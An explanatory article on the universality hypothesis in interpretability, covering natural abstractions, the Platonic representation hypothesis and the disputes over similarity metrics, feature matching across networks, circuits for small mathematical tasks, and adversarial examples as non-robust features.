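# The universality hypothesis for learned representations, and what a selection theorem would have to show to support it

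## What does the universality hypothesis claim?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that many different learning systems, including people and trained neural networks, come to use similar abstractions. It grew out of two fields. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, researchers kept finding what looked like the same internal parts in networks trained separately. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, researchers asked whether human concepts follow the structure of the world closely enough that a machine would find them too. Versions of the hypothesis differ on what the systems share, how exact the match is and which systems are included, so a finding can confirm one version without supporting another.

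### A network that detects dogs

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. In a typical design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activity in the previous layer and passes the result on if it is positive. The weights start as random numbers. Training feeds the network examples (here, labelled photographs) and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. During training it developed neurons that respond to a dog's head from any angle, although nobody wrote a rule for recognising dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how those neurons work.

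When the network processes a photograph, the resulting pattern of activity is its representation of that photograph. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in this activity, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a dog's head. Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to a single feature, but not always. InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It also builds a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the same information in the next layer across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Researchers therefore often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons, with the single neuron as a special case.

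A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together compute something identifiable. For example, the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network learned this, because it could easily have learned a cruder method, such as checking for eyes, fur and a snout regardless of their position.

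An abstraction is a summary of a detailed system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and drops the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Jenner and Chan, 2023), a long review of the alignment researcher John Wentworth's work, uses the example of a computer. One can ignore the electrons and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and track an idealised logic circuit, and in most cases still predict what the machine will do. A concept is an abstraction that a person or a trained system uses as a unit in its predictions or reasoning. The concept "dog", for example, leaves out the position of every hair but keeps enough information to predict barking. Two networks could both have this concept but encode it through quite different features, and versions of the hypothesis differ on whether that would count as a match.

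### From convergent learning to natural abstractions

An early, modest form of the claim appears in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which uses the term for separately trained networks learning largely the same features, either in individual units or in groups of units that together represent the same features. Li and colleagues trained four networks of one design on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights, and the networks' final accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They recorded every unit's activity over a set of test images and paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it best. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The networks therefore shared a core of features, but some features learned by one network were missing from another.

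Some of the mismatch may come from pairing units one to one. If one network uses six units to represent human faces and another uses five, a strict pairing leaves one unit with an unrelated partner, even though both networks represent faces equally well. Li and colleagues found that groups of units tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces across networks even where the individual units differed.

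Olah and colleagues made a broader claim, the third of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It extends to networks that differ in design and training data, both of which Li and colleagues had held fixed, and it covers the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Their evidence was that curve detectors and a few other low-level features appeared in several vision architectures, and also in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether the same pattern holds beyond low-level vision.

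They also saw that correlated activations cannot establish that two models have learned the same feature. A detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's whole body will fire on many of the same photographs, so a comparison by correlation may pair them. They are different features, though, because a fur coat would activate only the texture detector. A convincing test would first establish what each feature responds to, then find that same feature in many models, and then find the same weights connecting it to neighbouring features.

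Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divide the claim into two. Strong universality holds that the same core features and circuits will arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Weak universality holds that networks generally converge on analogous solutions that follow shared underlying principles, but that the features and circuits that implement them vary with the architecture, training settings and random initialisation. For the dog detector, the strong version predicts left-facing and right-facing pathways in every comparable network. Under the weak version, one network could have these pathways, another could use the cruder check for eyes, fur and snout, and the two might still count as analogous. Bereska and Gavves judge that the evidence favours the weak version. That version is much harder to refute, because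 it does not specify which principles the solutions must share.

Wentworth (2021) starts from the physical world instead of from networks. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits his hypothesis into three claims. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The third claim, which he calls convergence, is the universality hypothesis in its broad form. Wentworth regarded it as partly a mathematical matter, which is why selection theorems are relevant. These are proofs that a given selection process produces systems with a given property. A more recent, related idea is the Platonic representation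 hypothesis, that models converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts its origin, and EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes work by a Swiss team that questions what the similarity scores behind it mean.

The informal case for convergence has two steps. First, most ways of discarding information are useless, because they lose something crucial and keep a lot of clutter. Second, most systems need to predict similar things, because little of what happens in one place has a predictable effect on distant places. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the motion of its individual hairs, whose effects are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. Lang, Jenner and Chan accept that this rules out most possible abstractions for any reasonable system. They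 find it less clear how much the remaining abstractions will overlap between systems, which the argument doesn't establish.

### Four claims about a gear

Lang, Jenner and Chan separate the universality hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account of natural abstractions, and break the hypothesis into four sub-claims. Their main example is a rotating gear.

The universality hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One system may track a gear's rotation speed, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none tracks the exact thermal motion of one particular atom. On this view, nearly all systems draw from the same relatively small body of information, and the vast majority of information lies outside it.

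That alone would not give crisp concepts. If the gear rotates at speed ω and has temperature T, a system could track the mixture aω + bT, for some real numbers a and b, instead of tracking ω and T separately. Varying a and b smoothly gives a continuous family of abstractions, each of which keeps slightly different information. The next sub-claim is that the abstractions systems actually use form a roughly discrete set, which includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of them. The set is only roughly discrete because the best abstraction may shift a little with a system's values and surroundings, though too little for one natural abstraction to blend into another.

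Even if the natural abstractions form a discrete set, people and machines might learn different parts of it, so the hypothesis includes the sub-claim that general-purpose systems can in principle learn all of them. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but learns it from very few examples once it snows. If so, a future AI system's concepts should not be fundamentally alien to people, although a much larger system may track more detail than a human brain can hold.

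The remaining sub-claim is that people and machine-learning models are both among the systems that use natural abstractions. This could be true even if people don't yet use all of them.

These claims can fail separately. Suppose all networks used the same small body of information about gears, but each tracked its own mixture of speed and temperature. Someone looking inside a network for "temperature" would find no separate item for it, even though the networks shared the same information. So the hope of finding a particular concept in a particular network depends heavily on the discreteness claim.

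### Agreement between networks, agreement with people, and legibility

Discussions of universality often conflate three questions: whether networks agree with each other, whether they agree with people, and whether people can understand what they find inside a network. Strong universality, as Bereska and Gavves word it, concerns only agreement between networks.

The features in *Zoom In* show that the answers can differ. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and blur on the other, which is a good clue to the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. Several vision architectures have them, and people can understand them easily once they are described, but nobody had the concept beforehand. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated such a feature and were confused by it at first. By contrast, the neuron for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts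 responds to familiar things, but it is still hard to work with, because when one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, their single connection stands for 25 possible pairings.

Networks might also agree on features that people cannot make sense of. Bereska and Gavves point to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Some researchers take these to show that networks rely on features that are informative to the model but meaningless to people. Bereska and Gavves expect the gap between the features models use and those people understand to widen as models surpass human abilities, so they would define features without reference to human understanding.

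The claim that general systems can learn every natural abstraction bears on legibility because it implies that a person could learn any natural abstraction a network uses. But interpretability researchers also need to know which direction in the network's activity encodes that abstraction, and they can't infer this from the claim.

### Which systems does the claim cover?

Nobody has defined precisely which systems the hypothesis covers. Lang, Jenner and Chan report Wentworth's working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which roughly means systems of many interacting parts shaped by a series of small changes. Brains fit this description, as do networks trained by adjusting their weights step by step. An imaginary machine with enough computing power to simulate every atom would not need abstractions.

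Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that conditions of this sort leave the hypothesis with little content. Harwood describes two systems with different abstractions and asks whether a defender of the hypothesis would count them as a refutation. If one system has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue", and the defender would attribute the difference to the camera. A person who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one, and the defender would attribute this to the person's surroundings.

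The other two cases use a game on a 6-by-6 grid. The player moves a cursor, flips squares between black and white, and scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A program of unlimited length can win by listing what to do at each of the 36 squares. If training penalises length, a program will do better by grouping the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". Only the shorter program has the abstraction, and the defender can attribute this to different selection pressures. Suppose the penalty on length stays but the goal changes, so that the player scores for a white rim and a black 4-by-4 centre. This player will form "rim" and "centre" and not need the two halves. If the defender requires similar sensors, surroundings, pressures and goals, the universality hypothesis comes close to what Harwood calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that systems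 will share abstractions if they are the same in every respect.

The first commenter to reply accepts only one of these conditions, that the systems must share most of their environment. The commenter argues that systems with different sensors can still converge but need to be more capable to do so. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but came to use both concepts anyway. The commenter also holds that if systems under different pressures or with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the most obvious things to falsify the hypothesis, provided that the pressures reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the systems attain them. Later, the same commenter gives a reason to expect convergence. A system can do without natural abstractions if it uses enormous amounts of computation or data, and it can use bad abstractions and be wrong, but to reason correctly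 without enormous amounts of either, it has to use the natural ones. Another commenter imagines Harwood's two players on the same board, where each has to predict the other's moves and so has a reason to learn the other's categories.

This keeps the claim from being trivial, and it rules out the pixel players as counterexamples because neither is general. But someone then has to measure generality without looking at which abstractions a system uses, or a defender can excuse any failure by calling the system too narrow. Harwood makes a similar complaint in the thread, that people readily agree that many systems do not converge and then decline to treat this as evidence. The defender can still make one prediction that covers narrow systems too. Their abstractions may differ, but should come from the same discrete set and not from a continuum, which experimenters could test. Harwood also passes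 on Alex Altair's suggestion for quantifying "similar": small changes to a system's goal should barely alter its abstractions, and a large change in its abstractions should require an exponentially different goal. Harwood had found no work of this kind.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that abstractions converge under similar pressures and in similar environments, and that this convergence can depend on details of the learner. It compares this to the evolution of animal bodies. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move fast through water, but squid have a quite different body because they have no spine to build on. The main example is image classification. A barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make an ordinary classifier confidently label it a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at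 once, and the changes needed to fool them became ones that people could recognise. For example, an elephant had to turn green and grow spikes to pass for a dinosaur. Human-like concepts of animals thus seem to depend partly on how the classifier takes in its images. One reader objected that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are close to universal, which would leave little difference between this hypothesis and Wentworth's.

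According to *An Ontology of Representations*, current AI systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world that human instruments and theories have already filtered, not on reality as such. In the case of the dog detector, people chose which photographs to take and which labels to attach, so two networks may agree about dogs partly because of those choices.

### What depends on the answer

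How far the universality hypothesis holds determines how much of what interpretability researchers learn about one network will apply to others. Olah and colleagues compare interpretability without universality to cell biology in a world where every species had its own unrelated set of organelles. If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Researchers could study circuits in either case, but the science would be very different.

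For alignment, the question is whether an AI system has human concepts that its builders can refer to. People care about things like trees and other people, not about the quantum state of the world, so any goal that expresses what they want has to refer to abstractions. If a system's model of the world contains a sufficiently accurate representation of human values, its builders could make that representation the target of a relatively simple optimiser. *Convergence of abstractions* sketches this plan but says it is far from sufficient for building a safe superintelligence. Lang, Jenner and Chan see some benefit even if human values are not a natural abstraction, because simple internal representations of many other human concepts would make interpretability more likely to succeed. If the hypothesis is false, they suggest, more effort may have to go into making AI systems use human concepts.

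A partial match could be the most awkward outcome. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the lesson of the apple and the toaster to a language model's concept of good. That concept might agree with the human one in very many cases but diverge once a system optimises hard for it, and tests on ordinary cases would not reveal the difference.

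## How far do trained networks agree with one another?

Two networks rarely have the same number of neurons, and even when they do, neuron 12 in one need not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Most comparisons of whole representations therefore ignore individual neurons. Researchers give both networks the same inputs, treat each input's pattern of activity as a point in space, and check whether the points are arranged similarly in both networks. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model a photograph and the language model its caption.

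### Two similarity scores

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in two networks, averaged over all inputs. An input's nearest neighbours are the other inputs closest to it in a given network. If its three nearest neighbours are {a, b, c} in one network and {b, c, d} in the other, the overlap for that input is 2/3. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Unrelated networks overlap by chance, on average by k divided by the number of other inputs, which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 other inputs.

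Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all pairs of inputs at once. One first subtracts the average activity from every pattern in a network, then builds a table whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their patterns, a measure of how similar the network makes them. If the two networks' tables are A and B, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²).

CKA equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. It therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other. Suppose one network places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Every input has the same neighbours in the same order in both networks, so the overlap is 1 for any k, but CKA is about 0.90.

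The CKA score expected by chance also varies from network to network. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives it as √(pq)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and p and q are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions over which their activity spreads. With 1,001 inputs, unrelated representations score 0.1 on average if both have an effective dimension of 100, and 0.5 if both have an effective dimension of 500. Larger models often have higher effective dimensions, so their CKA can rise without their representations becoming more similar.

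### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks converge on one model of reality even when their objectives, data and kinds of input differ. The paper first compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented the photographs in similar ways, while weaker models varied more.

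They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, using 10 neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. Vision models from the CLIP family, which learn from images and captions together, matched the language models best, but they matched less well after further training on ImageNet classification.

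Huh and colleagues also cite experiments that join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. The joined network often still works, so the later layers can use the information they receive. The two networks may still have arranged their inputs differently, since the learned map can stretch and mix directions to correct for this.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks' representations converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, larger models are better able to reach the best of those that remain, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also derives convergence for an idealised class of learners, assuming that images and text carry the same information about the world. It acknowledges that real images and text don't. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much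 of what it is like to watch one, and a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. Researchers' preference for human-like systems might also produce some of the convergence.

The highest score between language and vision was only 0.16. That is about 16 times the chance level, but on average more than eight in ten of an input's neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether this mismatch was noise or a real difference. The later dispute is about the mismatch and whether the upward trend was interpreted correctly.

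### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the greater width and depth of larger models can each raise a similarity score on their own. Width raises the chance level of CKA. Depth matters because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, and the best of many chance scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.

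Their correction estimates the score the whole procedure would give if the models had nothing in common. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, compare all the layers again, and record the best score. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, with a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14, and a perfect score stays at 1.

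Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 image–caption pairs. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to nearby inputs showed no agreement after the correction. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

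They describe the global trend as largely gone, although a correlation of 0.45 is still some way from zero. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) argue in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that a wider network has more room to keep its features from interfering with one another, which would make its representation more like those of other networks. If so, some of the rise in scores with width reflects real similarity. That doesn't invalidate the shuffling test, which uses the activity of real networks, but the whole effect of width becomes harder to attribute to chance.

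### Larger collections of images

In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model may both pair them because nothing else is closer. With many cars, the vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle, while the language model may pick a caption that names the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement survives in collections where closer matches are available.

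Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. With 10 neighbours, the overlap between the two models' nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 on 1,024 image-text pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so enlarging the collection doesn't inevitably cause such a fall. When they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, the agreement between the vision and language models stayed roughly stable as the collection grew.

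The original measurements used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so they captured this coarser kind of agreement. Similarly, on a million pairs, the trend with capability disappears with 10 neighbours and returns with 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues also reran the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability by benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off among the newer models instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued on two of the original measures, which are closer to plain text prediction. They did not scale up vision and language models together, so the levelling off may partly reflect a limit of the vision models, though it appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

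Poor captions could explain the remaining gap, since a language model cannot represent what its text leaves out. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of different lengths for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the CKA between two vision models. The figure was only 51 to 58% for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the ranking of all pairwise distances in one model with the ranking in the other.

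Koepke and colleagues read this as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on fine detail. In support, RSA between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. But when they ranked distances only among images of the same class, vision-language agreement reached 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models, well above the figure for the full ranking. So the models share some structure within categories, and a simple division between coarse and fine doesn't explain all the results.

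### Neighbours, trees and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the contrast Gröger and colleagues found could come from either difference. It added a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

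After the same correction for chance, all 204 model pairs shared more links than expected, and this link overlap generally grew with model size. Across the pairs, link overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link or neighbour counted for exp(−d/τ), where d is the difference between the logarithms of its length in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If a link is 10% longer in one model, it counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, for 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and for almost nothing at τ = 0.01. Neighbour overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these settings, and tree overlap fell by nearly the same proportions. The rise in overlap with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative because a stricter rule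 lowers overlap anyway. The disagreement seems to depend more on distances than on whether the measure is local or global.

Shi and colleagues put these measures in order of strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement, the main sequence runs from strongest to weakest:

| What both models must share | What may still differ |
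|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | The orientation of the whole arrangement |
| All distances, up to one common scale (CKA = 1) | Overall size as well |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | How much longer one distance is than another |
| Each input's ranking of the others by distance | How distances from different inputs compare |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | The order within the k, and everything beyond them |

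The four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in the other, meet the third criterion and the weaker ones below it, but not the two stronger ones above. The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but the tree and the neighbour lists do not determine each other, so agreement on trees cannot be ranked above or below agreement on neighbour lists. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement on the strongest criterion, while its main evidence comes from criteria near the weakest.

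Shi and colleagues then re-examined the earlier results. On photographs with captions, they found the same fall in neighbour overlap as Koepke and colleagues, from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items. They attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because the 10 nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the input and so test finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues give a similar explanation. Overlap fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and barely at all for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. The finer test therefore does show a real difference between vision and language models.

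The reanalysis weakens the evidence from spanning trees. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.968. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

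Their most important challenge concerns the correction for chance. The threshold for the best pair of layers tends to follow whichever pair has the highest chance level. If that level grows with model size at least as fast as the raw CKA, subtracting it can remove or reverse the trend. Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The figures below are average rank correlations between CKA and model size, where 1 means that CKA rises at every step up in size:

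| Language-model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which fairly describes their evidence. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend statistically. The result also depends on trimming extreme activity values, which Huh and colleagues do before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The trend in neighbour overlap survived the other correction, but it can still depend on this trimming, which most summaries of the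 hypothesis don't mention.

Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models keep the same order of distances and only stretch them differently, as in the example of the four points. Such stretching explained almost none of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit. They also prove, for two simple kinds of model, that the training procedure and the objective affect which criteria independent runs meet.

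Architecture may matter too. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and an object-pushing task. The networks received their visual input from different pretrained vision models. Those that used vision transformers generally became more alike during training, but the one that used a ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained dissimilar to them. It also performed worst at planning in four of the five environments, so either its architecture or its poor performance could explain the difference.

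### Matching single features

None of these scores can test whether abstractions form a discrete set. In the gear example, one network might have separate neurons for speed and temperature, and another might have the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees, so each neuron responds to a mixture of both. Rotation leaves every distance and inner product unchanged, so the two networks get a perfect score on both measures. To test for discreteness, researchers have to match individual features across networks.

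*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neurons across five language models trained from different random seeds. The study correlated the neurons' activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 1 to 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same text as a neuron in the other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation. We can infer little from this low figure about features spread across several neurons.

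A sparse autoencoder is meant to find such features. It is an auxiliary network that splits another network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models and found that the sparse descriptions usually agreed more closely across models than the original activity did. They explain this by proposing that models largely agree on which attributes an object has, such as fur or four legs, but differ in how strongly they encode each attribute and in which direction. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every good model, though the exact distances between them would vary. This fits the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found. The scores Bangachev and colleagues used still compare arrangements of inputs, so they don't establish a one-to-one match between features.

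Feature matching is also complicated by the autoencoder, which may learn different features on different runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from the same network, changing only the random seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The problem appeared in all three language models they studied, and its size depended on the type of autoencoder. If two runs on one network share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between two networks isn't evidence that the networks differ. Researchers need to measure this variation before comparing networks, and they can't treat an autoencoder's features as a definitive list of what a network has learned.

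Another approach is to train one autoencoder on several networks together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) used a common set of features to reconstruct the activity of several vision models, so activity in one model could be used to predict activity in another. This avoids matching separate lists of features afterwards. But the training rewards common features, so finding them is weaker evidence of convergence than a match between lists learned independently.

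### Circuits for small mathematical tasks

Two networks can also share features and still compute with them differently. Researchers have compared whole circuits using tasks simple enough for them to work out the network's entire method. One such task is group composition. For example, a network receives two ways of shuffling five cards and has to identify which of the 120 possible shuffles has the same effect as doing one after the other.

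In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. Each shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer, and the correct answer matches best. A group usually has several basic sets of matrices that work this way. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found this method in networks of different designs and on different groups, but which sets a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied arbitrarily from run to run.

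Later work disputed which method the networks use. Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks that had learned to combine shuffles of five or six items. They found neurons that sort the shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all shuffles that move the third item to the top, and argued that the networks compute with these classes. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, revisited the evidence for both accounts and gave a fuller description that draws on each. They tested the description by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks they trained on five-item shuffles, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The remaining networks may use a different method, or the proof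 may be too loose.

Networks trained on modular addition can also learn different procedures. Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, on which 8 + 7 = 3. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that a small transformer placed numbers around circles and added them by rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) then showed that modest changes to the architecture or training settings could produce a different procedure. "Clock" networks add the two numbers' angles, while "pizza" networks work from the average of their two points on the circle. Some networks run several procedures side by side.

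McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one method. In their account, each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a different way, and the network combines these partial answers, much as someone can identify a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. They report this method in both transformers and simpler networks. The differences that Zhong and colleagues found remain, but this description is general enough to cover them.

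### Where the agreement is well supported

The best-supported finding about whole representations is that they agree on broad similarity. Capable vision and language models place many of the same things near each other, far more often than chance predicts, and models of the same modality agree in much finer detail. Whether the agreement between vision and language models grows with capability is less certain, because the answer can change with the number of neighbours compared, the size of the dataset, the choice of layer and how the activations are preprocessed. No study has yet shown that vision and language models converge on the same distances, as the Platonic hypothesis requires.

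There is good evidence that separately trained networks share some individual features, but no reliable estimate of how many. The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its random seed, so the claim that there is a discrete set of features remains largely untested. The circuit studies support weak universality better than strong universality. In small mathematical tasks, networks often use related methods but implement them with different components, and how closely related the methods look depends on how abstractly researchers describe them.

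## Are the shared features ones that people can understand?

Networks can share a feature that people cannot understand. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may both rely on a pattern that nobody can see, and a single network may have a concept that people lack but could learn. Comparing networks with each other cannot show whether people can understand a feature, so researchers also have to find out what people can recognise, name or learn.

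### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, are the best-known case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these alterations can work by changing features that predict the correct label but that people cannot perceive. Many researchers had previously thought that adversarial examples exposed flaws in the network, caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data.

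They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under attack. For example, suppose the average is 0.3, and a change too small to see can shift f by 0.5. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can lower the average to −0.2, so that it points to the wrong class.

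To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could help. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new training set would look mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested the network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

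They made two versions of the set. In one, they picked the target class at random, so what a person sees in the photograph says almost nothing about the label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. A network that relied on the visible animal would then learn to call dogs cats and would fail the test. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

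| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. Some visible information may have leaked into the random version, since a later analysis got a small amount of accuracy from it. Leakage can't explain the fixed-rule result, because the visible features in that version point to the wrong class.

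This experiment alone does not show that networks independently learn the same invisible features, because the new network could only learn what the original classifier had put into the images. The evidence for sharing is that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make a fixed-rule training set, then trained five architectures on it. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. One would expect this if architectures differ in how many non-robust features they share with ResNet-50, although five architectures is a small sample.

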